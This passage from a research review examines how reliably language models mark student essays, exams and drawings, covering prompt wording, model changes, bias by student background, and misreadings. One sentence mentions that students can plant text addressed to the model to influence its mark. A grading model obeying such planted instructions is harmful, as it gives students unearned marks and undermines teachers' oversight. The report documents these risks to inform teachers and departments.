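For Gemini, the choice of prompt changed the error by 3.3 marks, a third of the width of a degree class. For GPT, it made little difference. The full rubric helped none of the models: compared with no rubric, it changed the average error of Claude and GPT by less than a tenth of a mark and increased Gemini's by 1.26 marks. Corsi and colleagues don't know why. The result is awkward for departments because they tell students that they mark by the rubric, but may find that a model is more accurate without it.

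Telling the models what proportion of earlier work fell in each class cut the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It did not improve GPT's accuracy, and it lowered GPT's marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 on average.

No version was best for every model, but the differences at the top are small. The version that worked best for Claude came second for GPT, only 0.02 marks behind the best, and was about 0.7 marks worse than the best for Gemini. The differences between universities are harder to interpret. Gemini did best without a rubric overall but with the full rubric at Cambridge, and a version's rank at one university was a poor guide to its rank at another. However, these comparisons rest on only 27 to 87 assignments per university. With 27 versions and 27 Cambridge essays, the top version there may have come first by chance. A department choosing its own prompt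 needs more marked work than that, and separate work to test the choice on.

The error figures also understate how much a prompt's wording can change one student's mark. Two prompts can have the same average error and still give a particular essay different marks, because their errors can fall on different essays.

Rewording a rubric can change which models grade more harshly than others, even when the meaning stays the same. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For an English rubric used on American school essays, the correlation was only 0.56. A school looking for the most lenient model might therefore pick a different one depending on the wording.

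### Earlier work in the same conversation

A teacher with 30 essays may paste them into one chat, one after another. The model then processes each new essay along with the earlier ones and the marks it gave them, so the earlier essays can sway its marking, as they do with human markers.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether Grok grades reports differently when it marks them in a single conversation, using the first 50 of their reports. The model graded each report on its own in one condition, and graded them all in one conversation in the other two, in alphabetical order of file name or in reverse. They ran each condition three times and averaged the grades. Grades given in a single conversation differed significantly from those given independently. The overall level of the grades did not differ significantly between the two orders, but the students' relative positions did. The intraclass correlation,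 calculated here to ignore any general shift in grades, was 0.53 between the two orders, and 0.37 and 0.51 between each of them and independent grading.

Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. But single independent runs of Grok agreed with each other at 0.67 or more on the full set of reports. Averages of three runs should agree better than single runs, so the lower figures suggest that history has a real effect.

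It is less certain that history made the grades worse. Zhou and colleagues looked at how many of the 12 reports with low human grades also fell in the bottom fifth of the model's ranking. Five did (42%) when the model graded independently, compared with four (33%) and three (25%) in the two sequences. With so few reports, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

Kay and colleagues saw a larger shift in the overall level of marks. When the models had only the rubric and marked the essays separately, GPT-4o's average overall mark was 1.2 marks above the human average and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 below it. When they marked the essays one after another in the same chat, both averages were about seven marks above the human average, and the marks were more tightly bunched. The researchers suspect that the models gave higher marks as the chat went on, but they did not analyse the marks in sequence.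 They also used only one essay order, so they can't say which essays gained most.

Putting several answers into one request causes a similar problem. *Judged in Company* (2026), whose tasks include marking short science answers, reports that a model's verdict on one item depends on the others in the request. Its marking prompt stated that each answer "is graded on its own", so telling the model to ignore the other answers is not enough.

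Zhou and colleagues advise starting a new session for each batch of work. Their results support going further and starting one for every student, as Corsi and colleagues did.

### When the model changes

Providers replace their models every few months, and a prompt that a school tested in September may run on a different model by January. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000. In all five pairs, switching to the newer model made the marking harsher or more lenient by more than chance would explain.

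| Change of model | Average change in marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes go in both directions, even within one family, and a newer model isn't necessarily closer to the human marks. Sonnet 4.5's marks were on average 56 points below the human marks, and Sonnet 4.6's were 189 below. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two practice essays, its pupils' average mark would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks, even if their writing had not changed. Agreement with the human marks also changed in four of the five cases, sometimes improving and sometimes getting worse.

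These were all new versions with new names. Corsi and colleagues warn that a provider can also change a model's behaviour without announcing it. To watch for this, Sunkavalli had each model re-mark the same 12 essays during the study. Through this check, Sunkavalli found that the provider had withdrawn access to Sonnet 4 before the model had marked the English essays.

A school can run the same kind of check. Sunkavalli estimates that re-marking the same 20 essays after a model change would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. The school has to mark these essays with the old model in advance and keep the results, because that model may not be available later. If teachers have marked the essays too, the school can also correct for the new model's overall harshness. With 100 human-marked essays for each version, this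 correction removed the false 133-point drop on average, but not the models' errors on individual essays.

Switching to another company's model carries the same risk. The 12 models' marks had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their averages differed by up to 219 points.

### Averaging several models

If one model's mark is unreliable, a natural remedy is to ask three and take the average, as universities do with second markers. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* models have equally large errors and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Then

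$$\frac{\text{average squared error of the combined mark}}{\text{average squared error of one model}} = r + \frac{1-r}{n}$$

If the models' errors are independent, *r* is 0, and averaging three models reduces the root mean squared error to 58% of its original size. Adding more models would reduce it further. If *r* is 0.9, averaging three models reduces it only to 97%, and even a thousand models would leave 95%, because averaging can't remove an error that all the models make.

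The errors of Corsi and colleagues' three models were correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. All three marked too high or all three too low on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. At Manchester Metropolitan, the root mean squared error was 10.6 for Claude and 10.9 for each of the other two models. Averaging the three models' marks reduced it only to 10.5, almost exactly what the formula for averaging correlated errors predicts.

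Some of the shared error comes from the lecturers' marks. If a lecturer gives an essay ten marks too many, three models that mark it correctly will all appear ten marks too low. After allowing for the human mark, the correlations were still 0.74 to 0.78. These may include cases where the models correctly marked something the lecturer missed. But the compression in all three models is probably too strong to come from noise in the human marks alone.

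Averaging is still modestly useful to a university that doesn't know which model suits it, because the best single model differed between universities and the average was about as good as the best one everywhere. Agreement between the models doesn't confirm a mark, though, since the three agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate.

Averaging several runs of one model does even less, since it removes only the variation between runs. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two runs were enough to give every model a reliability of 0.80 or more, but the best model's error was still larger than a second trained marker's on three of four sets of English essays. Zhou and colleagues found that averaging three runs did not reliably help a model to identify the weakest reports. (Disagreement between runs can still be useful as a sign that a teacher should look at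 the work.)

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The study used 631 answers by German students who had searched the web to respond to a question in economics or medicine. Two to five people had rated each answer on a list of mostly yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it reached a clear conclusion. The researchers replaced one human rater at a time with a model and checked whether agreement within the group fell. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt maintained or raised agreement.

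Baumartz and colleagues' "ensemble" uses whichever model and prompt did best on each criterion rather than averaging the models' marks, so despite the paper's title, this doesn't contradict Corsi and colleagues. They tried 20,464 combinations, about 200 per criterion, and 85% of them lowered agreement. Picking the best of 200 after seeing the results makes success likely even if luck plays a large part, and the researchers call these best-case results. Some of the human raters also agreed so poorly that a model could raise agreement just by replacing the rater who differed most from the others.

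Different models could still suit different criteria. To establish that, someone would have to use one set of answers to choose a model for each criterion, then test those choices on another set.

Baumartz and colleagues suggest that future systems could also balance models with different biases. Combining a harsh model with a lenient one can offset their biases, but there are few such pairs among the models tested so far. In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 models were harsher than the human markers on the Brazilian essays, as were all three of Corsi and colleagues' models on the psychology assignments.

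## Validity and fairness: what a machine mark responds to

A mark is valid if it reflects the knowledge or skill the task is meant to measure, which specialists call the *construct*. A marker can agree with colleagues and give the same essay the same mark every time, yet still measure the wrong thing. Xiong and colleagues describe a score as the conclusion of an argument from what the student wrote to a claim about what the student knows. The argument fails if something else, such as the length of the answer, explains the score better.

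Suppose a science question asks what happens to particles when a substance gets hotter. A teacher gives the mark to answers explaining that the particles move faster. A second marker gives it to any answer that mentions particles and a rise in temperature. Out of 100 answers, 70 contain both the words and the explanation, 20 contain neither, and 10 contain only the words. The two markers agree on 90 answers, and their QWK is 0.74, as high as the best model reached with examiners in GCSE science. They both give the mark to the same 70 answers, but only the teacher gives it for the explanation. The second marker also gives it to ten students who have learned the vocabulary without the idea, so its marks don't show that these students need help.

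Xiong and colleagues distinguish two faults, and the second marker has both. *Construct underrepresentation* means leaving out part of what the task should measure, here the explanation. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means letting something else affect the mark, here the vocabulary. Agreement figures can hide both faults if most students who know the words also understand the idea.

### Keywords, length and long sentences

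The particle question is based on a real one. A news release from the University of Georgia describes a 2025 study in which Xiaoming Zhai and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model, grade middle-school students' science answers. If a student mentioned a temperature increase, the model tended to grade as if the student knew the particles were moving faster. Zhai calls this "over-inferring". Mixtral's accuracy was 33.5% without a human-written rubric and just over 50% with one. It relied on shortcuts most when the researchers gave it examples of graded answers without explaining the grades.

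Mixtral is now old, so these accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models. How much a rubric helps may also depend on the subject. The newer models that Corsi and colleagues tested gained nothing from the full psychology rubric, but its criteria are general, whereas a rubric for a science question can specify exactly what a marker should look for.

Essay-scoring software has relied on shortcuts since Project Essay Grade, which counted words and punctuation. Corsi and colleagues cite research from 1999 to 2014 showing that automated systems could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary. One of these papers is Perelman's *When "the state of the art" is counting words*. Length can predict marks well because students with more to say often write more, but padding an essay doesn't improve it.

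Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the psychology assignments in their main test to see what today's models respond to. The features included word count, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity, cohesion and writing errors. Many of them overlap, so the researchers reduced them to six components using principal component analysis, which combines measures that tend to rise and fall together. The six components kept about 80% of the variation. The researchers then calculated how well the components, together with the student's university, predicted the lecturers' marks and the weighted average of the three models' marks.

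| | Lecturers' marks | Models' average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness: marks per unit | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Sentence complexity and readability: marks per unit | +0.01 | +0.34 |
| Length and information density: marks per unit | +0.98 | +0.84 |
| Variation explained by all six components and university | 11.1% | 38.5% |

The other three components did not reliably predict either set of marks. Length was the strongest predictor of both the lecturers' and the models' marks, so the link between length and marks is not unique to the models. The clearest difference was in sentence complexity, which predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the lecturers'.

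Averaging the models' marks inflates the difference in the bottom row, because their errors partly cancel. But the features still explained 32.0% to 36.5% of the variation in each individual model's marks, about three times as much as in the lecturers' marks.

Noise in the lecturers' marks also widens the gap, since no feature of an essay can predict a random error. If two lecturers' marks had a correlation of 0.47, Dracup's lowest figure for compulsory units, the features would explain about 24% of the variation in the true marks (11.1% divided by 0.47). The correlation would have to be as low as about 0.35 for the features to reach even the lowest figure for a single model. Noise therefore probably accounts for only part of the gap.

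The result for sentence complexity is less certain than it looks in the table. The standard error for the lecturers is 0.17, so the data are compatible with anything from a penalty of about 0.3 marks per unit to an equal reward. The pattern also varied between universities. The models' marks correlated more strongly than the lecturers' with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

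The whole analysis is correlational. Students who write complex sentences may also make better arguments, and the models could be responding to the arguments. Testing whether style itself changes the mark requires changing the style while keeping the content the same.

### Changing only the style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects grades, using 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They wrote a good answer to each in standard academic English, then made three more versions: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10. In the prompt, the researchers instructed the models to judge only the content and added, "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard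 English."

Despite the instruction, both models gave the altered essays lower grades:

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama | Average loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, the losses were mostly close to zero. The only statistically significant loss was Qwen's 0.40 for non-native phrasing in maths. A correct solution to an equation is still correct when it is explained in slang, so the models had something more objective to grade.

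An essay is harder to restyle without changing its substance, because a more casual version may lose a qualification or a precise term. Some of the lost marks may therefore be deserved, since the researchers set the reference scores themselves and no independent markers checked that the versions were equally good. The researchers also invented the answers, and real students' writing may not differ so neatly. Still, nearly two points out of ten is a lot to lose for a difference that the model was prompted to ignore.

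Whether a penalty for style is valid depends on the task. GCSE creative writing reserves some marks for technical accuracy, so a marker should take marks off for bad grammar. In a history essay marked for its use of evidence, the same deduction would be invalid because grammar isn't what the mark is meant to measure.

It could also be unfair, because students' style depends partly on their schooling and the language they speak at home. People who call a marking model biased may mean any of three things:

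- It gives the same work a different mark when someone states that the student belongs to a different group.
- It marks some groups' work less accurately than others', even without knowing who wrote it.
- It rewards a feature, such as formal English, that is more common in some groups and irrelevant to the task.

Taking students' names off their work stops a model from reacting to the names, but it can still react to their phrasing. A model can also give the same mark when only the student's stated group is changed, and still mark non-native speakers' work less accurately.

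### Is the marking equally accurate for every group?

FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a 2024 study in which ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The model used the same six-point scoring guide as the human raters, and neither had information about the students' race. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the humans did, on average (3.2 versus 4.3), and White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

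The researchers could not explain why Asian American students lost more than others, but one cause might be that GPT-4o compressed the scores into a narrower range. It gave only three essays the top score, while the humans gave it to 732. Asian American students had the highest human scores of any group, averaging 0.6 points above the overall average, but GPT-4o's scores put them only 0.4 above it. Any marker whose scores rose by two-thirds of a point for each extra point from the humans would produce that difference, even if it treated equally good essays from every group alike. If this explanation is right, Asian American students still lose more than others, but the remedy is to fix the marking of strong essays.

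Older systems sometimes erred in the other direction. FutureEd mentions a 2012 study in which ETS's *e-rater* gave test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than humans did, possibly because some had memorised well-structured paragraphs that human readers recognised as off-topic. A school can't assume that a new model will be biased in the same direction as the last one.

A better test compares students from different groups whose work received similar human scores. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, did this with 12,100 essays by writers with 11 first languages. The essays came from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 other essays with human scores, then used it to score the 12,100. The public data include only each essay's human score band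 (low, medium or high), so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band.

The model scored essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese in every band the human raters assigned. The gap ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 points on a scale that runs to 5. The model moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

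Gayed can't tell whether this is bias or a real difference in quality, because the bands are wide, with the high band covering scores from 4.0 to 5.0. The human ratings give some support for a real difference. Raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers', and a group that writes better overall is likely to write better within each band too. Ranking all 11 languages by their share of high-band essays gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them (rank correlation of about 0.96). Hindi speakers, who are in neither regional group, ranked second by share of high-band essays and third by how generously the model scored them.

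However, a model that overvalued typical features of the stronger groups' English could produce the same order. The raters' original half-point scores would help distinguish the two explanations, but the public data don't include them.

An essay can contain clues about the student's background even without a name or label. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o guess the gender and first-language background of the students who wrote 5,592 American school essays, and score the same essays in separate sessions. When it guessed students' language background correctly, its average scoring error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers on a six-point scale, but the difference was close to zero when it did not. Scoring differed little by gender.

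This doesn't establish that GPT-4o marked students differently because it had classified them as native or non-native speakers. About 90% of the writers were native speakers, so labelling every essay "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o, whose accuracy averaged 82% across six essay topics. GPT-4o was more accurate than that method only on the one topic with many non-native writers, by 86% to 75%. The essays it correctly classified as non-native probably had more unusual phrasing, which could make them harder to score accurately regardless of how it classified the writer.

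Other researchers have found little bias. Yang and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 by Yancey and colleagues in which scoring bias did not vary significantly by gender or first language. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports no gender bias and no overall language bias in models that score essays in French, but it does report a small language bias in essays on which the human raters agreed only weakly.

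### When the model knows who the student is

A teacher may describe a student to a model in the hope of getting more suitable comments. Researchers can test how such descriptions affect the model's response by submitting the same essay with different descriptions of its author. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a survey of the risks of language models in education, reports Warr's finding that ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores in response to cues about race, social class and schooling.

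Less direct cues had smaller effects in a 2024 test on Punya Mishra's blog. Five models scored two versions of a passage, one mentioning classical music and the other rap. All five gave the classical version a higher average score, but by at most 2.2 points out of 100, and the blog reports only one model's difference as statistically significant.

More recent experiments have tested feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. They then repeated the request with a sentence about the student added to the prompt, and compared the words in the comments.

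When the prompt described the student as an English language learner, the comments contained more words about spelling, verbs and vocabulary and fewer about evidence and counterarguments. Essays attributed to Black students got more praise and more references to personal experience, while the same essays attributed to White students got more comments about claims and evidence. A student could therefore miss advice on a weak argument because the prompt mentioned their race or language background.

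When the prompt described the student as an English language learner, the 20 words most distinctive of that label made up 8.7% of the comments' vocabulary, compared with 4.9% when the prompt said nothing about the student. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers picked those words for being more common under that label, so the words themselves are better evidence than the size of the increase. Giving the model only a name associated with a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects.

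A teacher may want some of these changes, such as simpler wording for a student with a learning disability. Giving a student less criticism because of their race is much harder to justify.

Education Week (2026) points out that Tan and colleagues did not test the newest models; their most capable one was GPT-4o. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) tested six models, including the more recent GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 600 student essays and changed the gender information in two ways. In one experiment, they swapped gendered words in the essay, such as "he" and "she". In the other, they left the essay unchanged and told the model that it came from John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school.

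Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by a small to medium amount, but the reverse change had no reliable effect. The statement about the student had a small effect on GPT-5 mini, a medium effect on GPT-4o mini and a large effect on Llama 3. It had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The newer models therefore differ, and not all of them are free of the problem.

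These figures measure how much the meaning of the feedback changed, not how much worse it became. Some change is natural when an essay about a cowboy becomes one about a cowgirl. But when Du and colleagues read samples of the feedback, they found more language that left choices to the student when the cues were male, and more controlling language when they were female.

### Human markers have biases too

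The ETS researchers, Gayed, and Yang and colleagues all used human scores as their standard. If human raters undervalue a group's writing and a model does the same, comparing their scores will not reveal the bias.

Human judgement may also be biased. Tan and colleagues review research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students more praise and less substantial criticism, in some cases because they feared appearing racist. Tan and colleagues also cite studies that link teachers' lower expectations to stereotypes about students with learning disabilities and those learning English. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models are picking up biases that humans show.

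This evidence about teachers mostly concerns feedback and expectations, so it gives no figure to compare with the quarter-point loss in the ETS analysis. The experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Du and colleagues show that models can be biased, but they don't show that a teacher would have been fairer, because neither team gave teachers the same essays with the same labels.

A model's bias is easier to test for than a teacher's. Anyone can submit the same essay in separate sessions with different descriptions of the student, while a teacher would probably recognise the essay the second time. But a popular model can repeat the same bias in thousands of schools, far beyond the classes one teacher marks. The simplest precaution is to leave out names and group labels unless the student's needs require them.

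### Writing for the machine

Students have always tried to work out what their examiners like, and a model makes this easier because it can mark 20 drafts of an essay in one evening, which no examiner will do. A student can change one thing, ask for a new mark and keep the change if the mark goes up. This works better when the model is more consistent, because a higher mark is then less likely to be due to chance.

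If longer sentences raise the mark, students will learn to write longer sentences. Corsi and colleagues warn of an incentive to write for the model rather than for the discipline. They cite a survey in which 88% of British undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work, so most students already have a tool that can produce the style the model rewards. As more essays become equally polished, marks that depend on polish will distinguish less well between them.

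Models don't necessarily give higher marks to machine-written or longer work. Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, checked for both biases in the marking of macroeconomics answers and found no consistent evidence of either. Their questions came with sample solutions, which give a marker more guidance than an open essay does.

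Students can also try to influence a model's mark by planting text in their work that is addressed to the model.

A department can look for rewards of this kind before students find them. Jadhav and colleagues recommend that institutions test any grading model with altered versions of the same answers before using it. For essays, a teacher who hasn't seen the model's marks also needs to confirm that the altered version makes the same argument as the original.

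## Multimodal work: can the model read what the student made?

Most of the essays discussed so far reached the model as typed text, so it had nothing to decipher. Much student work takes other forms, such as a page of fractions, a circuit diagram, a painting or a film of a talk. Researchers call such work *multimodal*, and a model that marks it can misread it or misjudge it. For example, if a pupil correctly answers 7 but the 7 looks like a 1, a model that marks the answer wrong may have misread the 7 as a 1, or it may have read the 7 correctly and misjudged the answer.

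Misreading an answer and misjudging it lose the pupil the same mark, so agreement figures can't distinguish the two errors. The close agreement on the GCSE answers, some of which included handwriting, therefore doesn't show which kind of error remained. The errors need different remedies, because a clearer scan may prevent a misreading but won't help a model that reads the answer correctly and misjudges the mark it deserves.

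### Separating the two errors

*Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that separate errors in reading student work from errors in grading it. In one, four models received scanned worksheets with 288 handwritten arithmetic answers from middle-school students in Ghana. The models had to transcribe each answer and then mark it right or wrong.

The other experiment used 150 drawings by American elementary pupils, such as number lines and shapes, in which the drawing itself was the answer. Two maths teachers judged each drawing right or wrong, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged the drawings from the image alone, and then again with the image and a written description of what was on the page. The people who wrote the descriptions left out any verdict. (When the only marks are right and wrong, QWK is the same as ordinary kappa.)

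| Model | Arithmetic: read correctly | Arithmetic: marked correctly | Drawings: kappa, image only | Drawings: kappa, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 77% | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 | 76% | 84% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 79% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 95% | 0.38 | 0.43 |

These models are now old, so the scores are history, but the method would work on any model.

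On arithmetic, Gemini reached 95% accuracy and a kappa of 0.90, and it marked more answers correctly than it read correctly. Henkel and colleagues suggest that it used the mathematical context to make up for poor reading. It may also have misread some wrong answers as other wrong answers, since about half the answers in this set were wrong. If the right answer is 24 and the student wrote 17, a model that reads 11 will still correctly mark the answer wrong, but a comment about the "11" would confuse the student.

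GPT-4.1 read 86% of the answers correctly and marked only 79% correctly, so it must have misjudged at least 7% of the answers after reading them correctly. For example, one question asked for the length of a pipe when a fifth of it measures 3 metres. The student's working was muddled but reached the right answer, 15. GPT-4.1 copied out both accurately, then marked the answer wrong. The prompt asked only whether the answer was correct, though some teachers would have taken marks off for the working.

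Henkel and colleagues report that giving the models descriptions of the drawings raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.47, though the averages of the four models in the table are 0.25 and 0.46. This is good evidence that misreading caused much of the trouble, because the same models judged the same drawings better once someone had told them what was there. Gemini, which read arithmetic best, gained least, as one would expect if the descriptions were making up for poor reading.

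But the descriptions may have helped the model judge the drawings as well as read them. The people who wrote the descriptions had also judged the drawings, and even a neutral description can emphasize the detail that determines whether a drawing is correct, such as a jump on a number line that lands in the wrong place.

The models also seem to have fallen short of the human level. Their kappa of 0.47 can't be compared directly with the two teachers' 0.45, because it measures agreement with the settled verdict, while the teachers' figure measures agreement with each other. The teachers initially agreed on about 76% of the drawings. Where they disagreed about whether a drawing was right or wrong, the settled verdict had to side with one of them, so on average each teacher matched it about 88% of the time (76% plus half of the remaining 24%). The models matched it 72% to 75% of the time, even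 with descriptions. This comparison favours the teachers somewhat, because their own judgements helped to settle the verdict.

Ambiguous drawings don't explain the gap either. Henkel and colleagues estimate that experts could reasonably disagree about 10 to 20 of the 150 drawings, but each model got about 40 wrong, so each made at least about 20 errors on drawings with a clear answer. The researchers think the models lack teachers' unwritten knowledge of how children draw at a given age and what a class has been taught. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving the models this information.

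### Seeing the answer that ought to be there

Later models still have trouble with drawings, and some of their misreadings follow a pattern. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,030 images of maths schoolwork. The models answered questions about each image, such as how many squares the student had drawn. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 11 tested, then compared these answers with teachers' answers.

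All 11 models described student work less accurately when it contained a mistake. Among responses to the same problem, the gap was 6 to 10 percentage points. Messy work doesn't explain the gap, which remained when one of the researchers redrew 336 responses neatly, although the models generally did better on the clean versions.

Lucy and colleagues examined four models more closely. When these models wrongly described work that contained mistakes, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions matched what students with correct answers had drawn. One student drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and a model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. A model that makes this kind of error will tend to miss mistakes when it grades, which hurts the students who most need someone to notice them.

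This pattern also weakens a common test of whether a model can read handwriting. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) handwrote physics solutions, some perfect and some with typical student misconceptions, and had models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro mark them. The models made almost no errors on the perfect scripts and considerably more on the flawed ones. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is deciding how much credit a flawed solution deserves, not reading it. However, a model that read inaccurately and filled in the correct solution would also give a perfect script full marks. Ruling this out would require a record of what each model read in the flawed scripts, like the one Henkel's team collected for arithmetic.

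Some of the physics errors look like differences of judgement. In one script, the writer used 0.16 m for a distance given as 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, because the wrong value had affected everything that followed. The model had read the number correctly. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another physicist might have used different criteria.

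Lucy and colleagues also tried giving models teachers' descriptions. To avoid a weakness in the earlier experiment, they removed 262 images whose descriptions touched on whether the work was right. The descriptions improved the models' answers to questions about students' errors, but these answers were still less accurate than the models' unaided answers to other questions. The models' own descriptions helped almost as much as the teachers'. Some of the rise from 0.20 to 0.47 may therefore have come from having the drawing described in words, regardless of who described it. A teacher can ask the model to describe a drawing before marking it, then compare the description with the page.

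### A handwritten university exam

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, Rayed AlGhamdi used a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, to mark the handwritten midterm papers of 60 computer graphics students at a Saudi university. The model ran in Claude Code, an *agent*, which is a program that lets a model open files and carry out a long task by itself. The students wrote in Arabic and English, and the 20-mark exam included multiple-choice questions, explanations and a drawing task. After a single instruction, the agent read the mark scheme, divided nearly all the papers among ten copies of the model and finished in about 45 minutes.

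AlGhamdi compared the agent's marks with human marks on 20 of the papers. The totals had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 marks in either direction. The agent's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average. Its marks were also about as widely spread as the human ones, unlike the models' marks for the psychology essays. To test repeatability, AlGhamdi had the agent mark another 15 papers twice, a week apart. The intraclass correlation was 0.96. One total changed by two marks, but no student crossed a grade boundary.

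These results are good, but the sample was very small, with 20 papers for agreement and 15 for repeatability, all from one exam. The only human marker, AlGhamdi, taught the course and wrote the exam, but marked the papers without seeing the agent's marks. Without a second human marker, we can't tell whether a colleague's marks would have been closer to AlGhamdi's than the agent's were.

The agreement figures were also calculated after AlGhamdi compared the two sets of marks and corrected those that seemed mistaken, including raising eight human marks to match the agent's and overruling seven of the agent's marks. Both kinds of correction bring the totals closer together. AlGhamdi made no such corrections to the 15 repeatability papers, where the agent's totals were 1.18 marks above the human ones in the first run and 1.37 in the second. These are different papers, so the corrections may not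 explain the whole difference, but a teacher should be prepared for a bias of more than 0.68 marks.

The agent made both kinds of error. It misread one student's correction, giving the mark for a right option that the student had circled, then crossed out and replaced with a wrong one, although it had handled a similar correction properly elsewhere on the same paper. It also misread another student's drawing, giving full marks despite a line that should not have been there, apparently because of a note the student had written on the page. The agent also gave credit to answers that used the right terms without explaining the idea, much as Mixtral did with the question about particles.

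The agent's marking of the drawing question was the least dependable. When it marked the 15 papers again, it gave the drawing the same mark on only five, and the intraclass correlation was 0.52. With so few papers, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.80, so the true figure could be poor or quite good. Its explanations for marks lost on the drawing were fully accurate in 3 of 11 cases, compared with 93% across the whole exam. A department that checked only agreement with human marks would have missed the problem, because the QWK for this question was 0.74, about the same as for short written answers.

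*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used more material, with 485 handwritten undergraduate answers each marked on several criteria. The best model, an open one trained further on this kind of marking, reached a QWK of 0.73 with the examiner on the test answers, while pairs of human markers averaged 0.55. As with the GCSE answers, the model's higher agreement doesn't mean its marks are accurate. It may also have learned this examiner's habits from the extra training, which a colleague would have had less chance to do.

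Giving AI models the lecturer's solution can make a large difference to their marking. In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) had models mark quizzes that included hand-drawn diagrams. The lecturer wrote out a full solution by hand, and the system turned it into text for the models to mark against. Without this solution, the models marked too generously. According to AlGhamdi's review of this work, the full system's marks differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points out of 100, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The system also checks whether there is an answer on the page, so that the models don't mark a blank space.

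### Projects that mix text, images, code and video

A student project can contain all of these materials at once, and the marker has to relate them to each other. *Towards Robust Evaluation of STEM Education* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes PBLBench, a test built from about 500 projects in science, technology, engineering and maths. Depending on the subject, a project might include a report, diagrams, slides, code or a video. Ten education experts weighted 12 criteria, and 15 models then scored the projects. The table shows which model ranked the projects best in each subject.

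| Subject | Best model | Ranking accuracy | Model's average score | Human average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | o4-mini | 47% | 64 | 91 |
| Technology | o4-mini | 59% | 80 | 85 |
| Engineering | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 79 | 83 |
| Maths | o4-mini | 37% | 90 | 85 |

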